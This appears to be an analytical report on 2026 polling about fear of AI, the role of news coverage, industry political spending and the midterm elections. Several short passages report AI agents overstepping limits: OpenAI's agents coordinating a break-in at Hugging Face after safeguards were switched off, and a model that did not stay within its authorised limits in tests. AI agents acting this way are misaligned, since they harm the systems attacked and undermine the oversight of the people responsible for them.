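| Politico / Public First | 13 to 15 September | 2,064 adults, online | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| CBS News / YouGov | 16 to 18 September | 2,051 adults | Do you worry that AI will harm people by acting on its own, or that people will use it to harm others? | Most worry about AI acting alone, and even more about misuse |
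| Reuters / Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults, online | Is AI having a positive or negative impact on society? | Negative 39%, positive 11% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35% |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | Adults nationwide | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
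| Sacred Heart / GreatBlue | After the 3 November elections | Voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey | How concerned are you about misleading AI-generated political content? | Concerned: more than 70% |

The table shortens the survey questions. In early June, 27 per cent thought extinction likely, and in September, 37 per cent saw at least a significant risk. This isn't evidence of a rise either, because the surveys used different scales and one sampled only registered voters.

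### Has fear grown?

Surveys can show a change in opinion only if they ask the same question in the same way at different times, as the Reuters/Ipsos poll does. In August, 36 per cent of respondents said AI was having a negative impact on society. In September, 39 per cent said so, the highest share since the series began in March.

Part of any change between two polls is noise, because a sample can differ from the public by chance. If the August poll also had 1,277 respondents, the standard error of the difference between August's 36 per cent and September's 39 per cent is √(0.36 × 0.64/1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61/1,277), or about 1.9 percentage points. The 3-point rise therefore has a 95 per cent interval of roughly −1 to +7 points, so the true share may have risen by 7 points or not changed.

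Each poll would need about 2,000 respondents for a rise of this size to be just distinguishable from no change, and about 4,100 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Describing September's figure as "the highest since March" adds little evidence of a rise, because if opinion had not changed and Reuters/Ipsos had asked every month, September would still have had a one-in-seven chance of being the highest of the seven readings.

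The next table adds the other repeated questions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed about 1,300 people in February and March and again in June and July, and published the intervals in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the March results and those from April 2025.

| Question | Earlier | Later | Change in points, with 95% interval |
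|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (Aug 2026) | 39% (Sept 2026) | +3 (−1 to +7) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (Sept 2026) | −2 (−7 to +3) |
| Quinnipiac: the same question | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | +11 (+6 to +16) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | +8 (+4 to +12) |
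| Annenberg: AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 41.9% (Feb–March 2026) | 39.5% (June–July 2026) | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Annenberg: opposes new data centres nearby | 48.9% (Feb–March 2026) | 60.6% (June–July 2026) | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

The Quinnipiac intervals assume that every wave had the March poll's 3.3-point margin of error, and the Gallup interval assumes 1,000 respondents a year.

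Opinion of AI clearly worsened between 2025 and early 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 56 to 70 per cent. The evidence for a further change in September is weak. People gave almost the same answers to Quinnipiac's March question after the break-in, the thread and Dario Amodei's essay. But that question is about day-to-day life, and people can become more afraid of extinction without expecting their daily lives to get worse. Quinnipiac's March release has no figure on human survival, so the 73 per cent can't be compared with a March result.

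Polls with similar questions also give similar results. In June, *Polls* (2026), a blog post that quotes a Futurism article, reported a Pew Research Center survey in which 40 per cent expected AI to have a negative impact on society and 16 per cent a positive one. Annenberg's figure for early summer was 39.5 per cent, and the Reuters/Ipsos figure for September was 39 per cent. These organisations don't use identical wording, so the match may be partly coincidence, but it fits the view that general opinion of AI changed little over the summer.

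Over a longer period, surveys show no steady rise in concern about AI. The share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent by 2025, then rose back to 39. Pew has asked since 2021 whether people feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in late 2022, then jumped to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023 and stayed close to that, at 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) report in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* that a majority is nevertheless open to AI's help with everyday tasks. The share of Americans using chatbots rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026, so familiarity has not made concern go away.

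### Worry and salience

In *The Argument*'s poll, 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 2 per cent did both.

About 7 per cent of the voters who thought extinction likely named AI as a top issue (2 out of 27), compared with 5 or 6 per cent of the others (4 out of 73). These shares are too close to tell apart because they are based on rounded percentages. Most of the voters who named AI as a top issue in June did not expect it to kill everyone, and probably had jobs or data centres in mind.

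Several things may explain why a belief in doom has so little effect on what people name as top issues. Jain argues that a danger stays theoretical as long as people don't see it in their own lives. People may also have had no settled opinion about extinction before a pollster asked. When asked about top issues, they have to weigh AI against other concerns, such as food prices. People also seem to expect AI to hurt others more than themselves. In March, Quinnipiac found that 70 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 per cent of working Americans were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete, up from 21 per cent a year before.

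Two months of news about extinction did not make AI a voting issue for many people in the elections of 3 November. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that the Republican polling firm Cygnal found AI ranked last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent.

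Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Both results can be right, because a voter who picks the economy when allowed only one reason can also tick "major factor" for several subjects. A campaign manager needs the single-choice question to learn what will decide an election, but can use the "major factor" question to learn what might lose a candidate some goodwill.

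Opposition to data centres is also a poor measure of fear of AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 per cent opposed a data centre in their community. Asked to explain in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills, while 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its industry. Quinnipiac had also found 65 per cent opposed in March, but it read opponents a list of three possible reasons, and 72 per cent agreed that electricity costs were one. A reason can look several times as common when it is read out as when people have to think of it themselves. The steep rise in the Annenberg data on data centres may therefore reflect anger about water and electricity far more than anything agents did at Hugging Face.

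### AI acting alone and people misusing it

Americans worry more about people using AI to cause harm than about AI escaping human control, which was the subject of September's alarm. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. Respondents had to choose one, so those who didn't choose autonomous agents may still worry about them. CBS News asked about each danger separately and found majorities worried about both, with more worried about human misuse.

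Misuse is easy to imagine because nearly everyone has met a scammer. It is also a broad category that includes both a cloned voice asking a grandmother for money and a terrorist using a model to design a virus, so the 52 per cent mixes immediate harms with existential risk. Some respondents may have been thinking of the companies themselves, since 74 per cent told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

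When Annenberg asked about separate areas of life, people were most likely to expect harm from AI where humans would misuse it or use it carelessly. In June and July, 69 per cent expected a negative effect on privacy and data security, 61 per cent on children's safety online, 58 per cent on jobs and 51 per cent on the accuracy of online news. In the spring, 57 per cent had expected a positive effect on medical research and 16 per cent a negative one. So most people's attitude to AI depends on the area of life.

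Chapman's ranking suggests that deepfakes and other synthetic media are among the top worries about AI misuse. In Sacred Heart's poll of voters in three north-eastern states, more than half believed they had come across political content made partly with AI during the 2026 campaign, as did more than two thirds of those aged 18 to 34. These figures measure suspicion as much as exposure, because respondents could not count AI content they did not recognise.

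In Quinnipiac's March poll, 56 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat confident that they could tell a real video from an AI-generated one, and 28 per cent said they had shared a video that they later found out was AI-generated. In the British data on deepfakes, only 17 per cent felt confident of spotting one. The British may be more modest, but the 39-point gap more likely comes from the answer options, because "somewhat confident" is easy to choose and many of the British respondents said they were unsure.

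### Party, sex, age and use of AI

| Group | Opinion and poll | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Very concerned about AI (Quinnipiac, March) | Democrats 49% | Republicans 28% |
| Party | Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, June–July) | Democrats 80% | Republicans 58% |
| 2024 vote | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico, September) | Democratic voters 72% | Republican voters 61% |
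| Sex | Very concerned about AI (Quinnipiac, March) | Women 44% | Men 32% |
| Age | AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg, June–July) | Ages 18–29: 47% | Ages 65 and over: 30% |
| AI use in the past month | The same question | Never used it: 54% | Used it many times or almost daily: 29% |

Fear of AI is less partisan than most subjects in American politics. In Politico's poll, 17 per cent of voters on each side thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, a similarity that Blaze Media stressed. Overall concern was 11 points higher among Democratic voters, however, mainly because more of them saw a significant risk. The parties differ more on what to do about AI and how fast to develop it. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Some Democrats may answer such questions partly based on their opinion of the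 Republican president, who rejects limits on AI. CBS News concluded that views on AI don't closely follow party or age.

In the Quinnipiac poll, women were more concerned than men and less excited (31 against 40 per cent). Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that women were more in favour of a pause than men but also more sceptical that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, so a greater belief in superintelligence can't explain their caution.

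Young Americans have grown much more hostile to AI. In Gallup's surveys, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 36 per cent in 2025 and 47 per cent in 2026. Quinnipiac found Generation Z the most pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs, with 81 per cent expecting fewer jobs, against 57 per cent of people born before 1946. But Generation Z (78 per cent) and baby boomers (82 per cent) were about equally concerned about AI in general. The widest age gap in 2023 was over extinction, with 60 per cent of adults under 30 telling YouGov they were concerned that AI could cause it, compared with 30 per cent of those over 64. Young adults were also much more concerned than older ones about asteroids and aliens, so the gap was not specific to AI.

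Frequent users of AI were once more fearful of it than people who never used it, but later surveys found the reverse. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63 per cent of frequent users were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used it. In the Annenberg survey of 2026, people who never use AI are the most negative, and in Chapman's survey 55 per cent of them feared its effect on politics, compared with 46 per cent of weekly users. The surveys asked different questions, and someone can like today's AI tools and still think later ones might be fatal. The users also changed, from early adopters in April 2023, many of them presumably young, to a group that included a large share of office workers by 2026.

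People also move between these groups. Between the two Annenberg waves, the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 to 21 per cent, which is odd because other polls show use growing. Negative views rose from 46 to 54 per cent among non-users and fell from 34 to 29 per cent among frequent users. These changes could reflect polarisation, but they could also occur without anyone changing their mind, if disappointed users gave up AI and were then counted as non-users.

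### Other countries

In a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the highest shares of any country. The share was 16 per cent in South Korea, and the median across the countries was 34 per cent. The most common answer was equal concern and excitement. Americans are therefore unusually worried, and findings about them should not be generalised to the rest of the world.

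The AI Monitor is an annual survey that Ipsos (2026) runs in many countries. Earlier editions found the most nervousness in English-speaking countries and the most excitement in parts of Asia. In the 2026 edition, 54 per cent said that products and services using AI had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years, and 66 per cent expected them to do so in the next three to five. Forty-nine per cent agreed that AI's potential benefits to society outweigh its environmental costs. None of these questions measures fear of losing control, and people who expect profound change may dread it.

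Ipsos (2026) also surveyed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google in September and October 2025. It interviewed them online, as many international surveys do. This excludes few people in Belgium but a large part of the population in India, where those left out are poorer, more rural and less likely to have used AI. Some of the enthusiasm for AI that online surveys find in developing countries may therefore be limited to educated city-dwellers. Google sells AI and so has an interest in which questions are asked, although its funding doesn't make the answers false.

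Fear of losing control is common in Russia too. Between 3 and 6 November 2026, the pollster Russian Field asked 1,800 adults online whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Eighteen per cent said definitely justified and 41 per cent probably justified, a total of 59 per cent, although Komsomolskaya Pravda reported "more than 60 per cent". Sixty-eight per cent of people over 60 called the fears justified, against 49 per cent of those under 30, the reverse of the American age pattern in 2023. But the surveys may not measure the same thing, because Russian Field asked people to judge a fear that others hold, while YouGov asked about their own.

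Comparing surveys across countries can't easily show that news coverage makes people afraid of AI, because countries differ in other ways too. South Koreans hear a great deal about AI and are among the least concerned, but South Korea also has a large technology industry and its own politics and history with robots.

### Did the coverage do it?

Even if the 3-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll was real, attributing it to news coverage would require showing that opinion would not have changed without that coverage. Comparing the 69 per cent of respondents who said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown with the rest would not be enough, because their fear may have come before the reading. Those who did become more afraid may also have been reacting to the Hugging Face break-in itself, which any accurate report would have conveyed.

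A convincing study would interview the same people shortly before and after a wave of stories. It would ask about the danger the stories described and about something the news had ignored, to detect a general change in mood. It would use software on people's phones to record what they saw, instead of relying on their memory. It would also need some people who missed the stories for reasons unrelated to their views.

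Any survey that happened to be under way when Coxon posted his thread on the evening of 8 September could compare the answers of people interviewed before the post with those of people interviewed after it. No pollster seems to have published that comparison.

Researchers can also randomize the timing of news coverage themselves. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on agreed policy subjects in randomly chosen weeks. In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), they report that discussion of those subjects on Twitter rose by about 60 per cent over the following week, relative to a normal day's volume. Opinions in the posts moved about 2 points towards the stories' position. The study measured posts and did not interview anyone. The same method would work for stories about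 AI agents if editors agreed to it.

Among the 2026 polls, Annenberg's comes closest to the panel design, because 1,241 people took part in both waves. Following the same people removes much of the random variation that comes from sampling different people. For the change in expected harm to the United States, the interval was −7.2 to +2.4 points when Annenberg compared the two samples, and −5.1 to +2.3 when it measured each person's own change. People's answers in the two waves correlated at only 0.64, so many gave a different answer four months later, though the average barely moved. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was also flat, at 78 and then 76 per cent. Annenberg's report doesn't compare people who had heard more with people who had heard less.

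The second wave ended on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and one day before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Annenberg therefore has a good record of what more than 1,200 people thought of AI before the alarm. Interviewing the same people again would allow a before-and-after comparison for September on any repeated questions. The new interview could also include a question about human survival and a list of the autumn's stories, but there would be no earlier answers on survival to compare with.

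## Who uses the fear of AI, and what politics does with it

Almost everyone who speaks publicly about the fear of AI has something to gain from raising or lowering it. Companies want customers and tolerable laws, foundations want results from their grants, and politicians want votes. These interests are a good reason to check their claims, but they don't prove the claims false.

### Does doom sell?

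In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a seller's claims about a product but condemns the product. Cambridge Analytica, for example, boasted that its psychological profiles could sway elections. Many critics called this sinister without asking whether it was true, which gave the firm free publicity. Britain's data regulator later found that the firm's methods were mostly ordinary commercial techniques.

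Extinction warnings are open to the same charge. Ball suggests that alarm can become a way of selling AI, since a technology able to wipe out civilisation must be very powerful. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready, and makes inexperienced users more likely to accept its mistakes.

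A claim can help a seller and still be true, however, so the best defence against criti-hype is evidence from outside the company. There is no such evidence for a chief executive's estimate of the probability of extinction, but there is some for the July break-in. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. METR then examined the agents' messages, although The Nation notes that OpenAI had brought the investigators in.

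Nobody seems to have tested whether extinction warnings make customers buy more. Political evidence suggests the warnings harmed the industry. Mills reports that the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said at a *Newsweek* discussion that executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks had reinforced people's anxieties. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia used his victory speech in November to attack "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning of extinction. But business customers matter more to these companies than voters do. A software firm choosing a coding tool may well want the one whose maker calls it dangerously capable, so a warning that hurts the industry politically could still help a company win contracts.

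### Pauses and shelved releases

A company that warned about AI only to advertise its products would have little reason to hold them back. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training again in September after more trouble with its agents. On 28 September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

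These acts cost money, so they count against the idea that the warnings are purely for show. They are much weaker evidence that the companies believe AI could cause human extinction. After its agents had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI would have had reason to pause even if nobody there believed that, because another intrusion could bring lawsuits and an official investigation.

Some commitments that required sacrifice have also disappeared. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. Seven months later, Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. His position is consistent if he thinks a pause by one company only gives the lead to a less careful one, but it also means Anthropic accepts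 the disadvantages of slowing down only if its rivals do.

### A bid for favourable rules

Investors and politicians who dismiss the alarm usually explain the companies' motives differently. According to The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, the venture capitalist David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. In Sacks's version, frightened politicians pass laws that only the largest companies can afford to obey.

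Safety rules could plausibly favour large companies. If a yearly safety audit costs $20 million, it takes 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and 20 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small companies from the heaviest duties, as California's 2025 law on the most powerful models does for developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less. Such exemptions protect start-ups, but a strict licensing system could still keep out rivals large enough to compete with the leading companies.

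The industry's political spending is the best evidence on this question, because people in the industry have funded opposite policies. Amodei and other advocates of AI safety fund Public First, a group that promotes candidates who want stricter rules (not the London research firm of the same name that ran Politico's September poll). Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz back Leading the Future, which wants Congress to replace state laws with one light national framework. Avoiding 50 sets of state laws would also benefit AI companies, so the charge of seeking favourable rules applies at least as well to people who play down the danger as to those who stress it.

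### Tarbell's grants and *TIME*'s cover

Critics on the right apply the same suspicion to the foundations that pay for journalism about AI. "The AI Tipping Point", by Harry Booth, Naomi Nix and Billy Perrigo, appeared online in mid-September 2026 and was the cover story of *TIME*'s 12 October issue. The conservative site Townhall (2026) complained that the article imagined a worst case to frighten readers. It also said that Booth and Perrigo were affiliated with the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropy supports, and that *TIME* had reportedly not disclosed this to its readers.

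Townhall relied on a post by the writer Jordan Schachtel, who said that Tarbell funded two of the three reporters. The two versions of the charge differ, because "affiliated" could describe someone who finished a fellowship years ago, while "funded" suggests that Tarbell was paying part of a reporter's salary when the article appeared. Neither Townhall nor the post gives a date or an amount.

Tarbell is open about its programme as a whole. Schachtel had attacked it earlier in Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, and took the figure in the title, an average payment per article, from Tarbell's public accounts. He also quotes the notice under grant-funded articles that names Tarbell as the supporter. The fellowships place reporters in newsrooms for up to two years, and he lists *TIME* among the hosts. The dispute is about whether this article should have carried such a notice. It should have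 if Tarbell was paying either man at the time, but a line in the author's biography would have been enough if the link was a past fellowship.

*TIME*'s disclosures also point to other interests. In a staff memo of 31 August, TIME (2026) announced a significant investment in AI coverage. It had just published a cover story based on "unprecedented access" to OpenAI, and it planned to make its AI newsletter a daily and hold its first AI leadership forum in Washington the next year, after events in Davos, Cannes, New York and San Francisco. It had licensed its archive to OpenAI in 2024. A magazine that needs AI executives for interviews, events and income has reasons to please them, which work against any influence from Tarbell. In the memo, *TIME* also introduced Nix, the third author, as a new senior correspondent in Washington who had covered Meta and other social media companies for the *Washington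 Post*.

Tarbell's influence will probably grow. Editor & Publisher's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (2026) describes it as close to the AI safety movement. Its $10 million is due to last until the end of 2027 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). If all of the money went to articles at $7,600 each, it would pay for about 1,300, or nearly 90 a month. Allaham and colleagues collected about 480 articles a month on AI's harms from 157 outlets, and could retrieve only a quarter of those they had selected. Tarbell could therefore pay for a noticeable minority of the coverage, but far too little to explain why AI's harms are in the news at all.

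Researchers could test whether Tarbell's grants change what reporters write. They could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, and count the risks each group covered before and afterwards. Without such a comparison, nobody can say whether Tarbell makes reporters worried about AI or picks reporters who already are.

Townhall makes the same charge against Jacob Coxon, who received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a programme that it links to Moskovitz. A scholarship received four years before he resigned shows that he belonged to this community, but it is weak evidence of who directed his resignation. Townhall concedes that none of these ties makes the concerns unfounded.

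### The charge of distraction

On 14 September Lennard argued in *The Intercept* that it hardly matters whether the technology executives are sincere, because talk of existential risk lets them avoid addressing the harms their products already cause. She also found the timing suspicious, since the warnings came just as people of all political camps were uniting against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) likewise claims that the threat of an apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation.

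Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction among readers of headlines. Local votes on data centres offer a rougher, real-world test. If the alarm had drawn voters away from more immediate problems, developers should have done better in these votes after September than before. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 contests on 3 November, two months after Coxon's thread. Towns that vote on data centres tend to dislike them already, so the result can't rule out a small effect, but it fits badly with a large one.

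The critics have a stronger argument about blame. Ball objects to reports that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue" at Hugging Face, as if it were a criminal with a will of its own. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who notes that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. In her view, the company simply lacked proper security. The linguist Brigitte Nerlich similarly criticizes the investigators' report, which described the agents in roles such as "coordinators" and "recruiters" but did not treat the company as an actor with its own duties.

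This matters for policy because a story about negligence leads to liability law, while a story about escaping machines leads to limits on building them. Both accounts can be true, since weak security explains how the agents got out but not why so many of them worked together on an attack. Persily, who takes existential risk seriously, thinks liability law could deal with some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk.

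*The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* also covers the danger of systems that obey, citing a 2024 report by the journalist Yuval Abraham that the Israeli army used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. This danger comes from what people order a system to do, so making AI perfectly controllable would not remove it. The same magazine also published the opposite argument, that the agent incidents of 2026 make the larger danger real and call for aggressive regulation.

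Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that AI companies should stop building the technology if they believe their own warnings, and that they are misleading the public if they don't. The companies usually reply, as Amodei does, that someone less careful would build the same thing.

Some of the safety camp's money has supported a politician who worked on AI's present harms. It helped elect Manny Rutinel to Congress, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* calls him an architect of Colorado's AI law. That law, passed in 2024, mainly concerns discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, the kind of harm that talk of extinction is said to draw attention away from.

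### Trump, the accord and the Sanders bill

President Trump at first dismissed the September alarm. By 14 September, Axios reported, he had rejected guardrails for AI and written that the only guardrail it needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Fortune reports that he opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. In the October poll Fortune reports, 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI.

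On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies joined voluntarily, and no court can enforce the accord, although Trump called it "morally binding". That day he also promised never to "stifle" AI. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

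The timing is consistent with public fear having forced Trump to change course in two weeks, but it proves very little because so much else happened in that period. The company heads had asked for a managed pace, the United States and China had agreed to talks on the subject on 25 September, and elections were five weeks away. The accord also included much of what the companies had already offered to do. Evidence that opinion mattered would have to come from inside the White House, such as a memo or an official's account that named the polls as the reason.

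Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont took the warnings furthest in Congress. He has put forward a bill on superintelligence, and Ball quotes him telling the BBC's *Newsnight* that one would have to be a "moron" to ignore the experts. Unusually, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon also demanded federal action. But The Straits Times reported in September that the House of Representatives was in recess until November, so nothing could pass before the election.

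The Democrats then won both chambers of Congress, but that may not be enough to pass the bill. Opponents can block most laws in the Senate unless 60 of its 100 members vote to proceed. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. These thresholds make it easier for a group to stop new rules than to pass them. After the election, Jesse Hunt, the spokesman of Leading the Future, reminded supporters of regulation that they need 60 senators.

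The states have therefore acted first. Colorado passed its law in 2024, and California and New York passed theirs on powerful models in 2025. All three laws came before the break-in and Coxon's thread, so the fears of September 2026 can't have caused them. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) counts more than 1,000 AI bills in the last two state legislative sessions. Cato, a libertarian think tank, worries that one state's rules could in effect bind the whole country. That possibility is also why the national framework that Leading the Future wants matters so much to its backers.

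### What the committees bought

Leading the Future and Public First are networks built around super PACs, American political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. NDTV Profit gives these figures for the 2026 cycle.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
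| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on the Alex Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's success rate of 85 per cent looks far better than Public First's 59 per cent, but it backed many candidates in safe seats. Suppose a committee supports 40 people who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning and eight who each have a 40 per cent chance. On average 41 of them will win, even if the committee's money changes nothing. (Two of the 48 races were still undecided when NDTV Profit reported.)

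In the June primary, Bores, an architect of New York's AI law, lost his bid for a seat in Congress. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes him as buried by the technology industry's money, but the AI faction that supported him spent nearly twice as much as the one that opposed him. Either the smaller sum still decided the race, or voters had other reasons for their choice.

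The victory also cost Leading the Future funding. Brockman had given $25 million and planned to give the same again, but withdrew the second gift after massive protest from OpenAI's employees. The investor Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, said he would not donate again. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that AI committees changed tactics when they met opposition from both parties, and Miller and colleagues report that both networks largely stayed out of most general elections.

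The exception was South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent heavily on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* puts the total at $4.8 million, while NDTV Profit puts it at more than $4.1 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI committees backed lost their races.

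*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) tracks the combined election spending of the AI and cryptocurrency industries. In the 12 competitive races with a result by the morning after the election, the side they backed lost nine, and they had spent $74.7 million on the losing side. More than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in one Ohio race, and White's figures for the other races put AI's share at roughly $7 million, so the losses are weak evidence that voters were rejecting AI.

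The losses also came in a year when Republicans were losing across the country. According to early exit polls from CBS News (2026), Trump's approval was 38 per cent, and about six in ten voters said he was a factor in their House vote. The Republicans Public First supported did badly too. To show that AI money hurt a candidate, someone would have to compare the Republicans who received it with similar Republicans who did not.

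Even winning candidates did not always support their backers' positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Donalds could benefit from the advertisements and still side with voters because a super PAC cannot make a candidate keep a promise.

### AI and the vote of 3 November

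As in earlier surveys, AI looked far more important in midterm polls when voters could name several issues instead of one.

| What pollsters asked voters | Answer |
|---|---|
| The most important issue for the vote (*New York Times*/Siena, October) | AI and data centres: under 1% |
| The importance of 11 issues (Gallup) | AI and data centres: 10th, ahead of climate change |
| Whether the issue was a crucial or major factor (NBC exit poll) | Data centres: 56% |
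| Whether the issue was a major factor (CBS exit poll) | Government corruption: about 90% |
| What AI will do to society (NBC exit poll) | More harm than good: two thirds |

According to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, the 56 per cent combines 23 per cent who called data centres "crucial" and 33 per cent who called them "major". By comparison, about nine in ten voters said the same of corruption, and about as many said it of the cost of living. Cato notes that AI came last among issues in several of the NBC polls. Most voters had evidently formed a bad opinion of AI, but few of them chose a candidate because of it.

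If 1 per cent of voters chose a candidate based on AI alone and 80 per cent of them picked the Democrat, the Democrat's lead would be 0.6 percentage points larger than if they had split evenly. That is enough to decide a few close races but much too little to explain the Democrats' victory.

In the states for which Cato gives figures, people who called AI an important factor were more likely to vote Democratic. This doesn't show whether their concern about AI or their support for the party came first, because voters who already support a Democrat may adopt the candidate's complaints about data centres. CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area, but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

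The claims of a political advantage come from groups with a stake in the issue. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a Hart Research poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in contested areas. Climate Power, a campaign group that opposes many of these projects, published the poll. In the AP-NORC poll a month earlier, few Americans thought that either party had an advantage on AI. Both results could be right, because data centres and AI are different subjects and the 21-point figure is only for voters in contested areas.

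Polls had found that AI disinformation in elections was among people's top fears. Cato reports that it again failed to disrupt an election, and credits this partly to voters' discernment. There was no disruption as far as anyone can see, but that doesn't show that voters were discerning. People identify fakes poorly in experiments, and a campaign without a scandal could equally mean that few people saw the fakes, or that most of those who did already agreed with the message.

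### When worry moved a decision

Data centres give the clearest evidence that public worry changed something, because people could vote on them directly. On 7 April, 66 per cent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a measure on tax-increment districts, which pay for construction out of later growth in property taxes. The question on the ballot was whether voters should have to approve any such district over $10 million (Route Fifty, *Data centers hit the ballot this year*, 2026). The city already had a project backed by Trump, and the measure restricted only later ones (Katzenberger, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*, 2026).

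On 2 June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86 to 14 per cent, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). Governing reports that the developer of a proposed data centre there had already withdrawn in March and said it would not take part in the ballot campaign. The company probably withdrew because of the opposition and the prospect of losing the vote.

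Of the opponents' 40 victories in November, 27 were approved measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and 13 were rejected proposals that would have supported or eased construction. Cato adds that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and that some were outright bans while others only required approval or changed zoning. The results show strong opposition in certain places more than a national movement.

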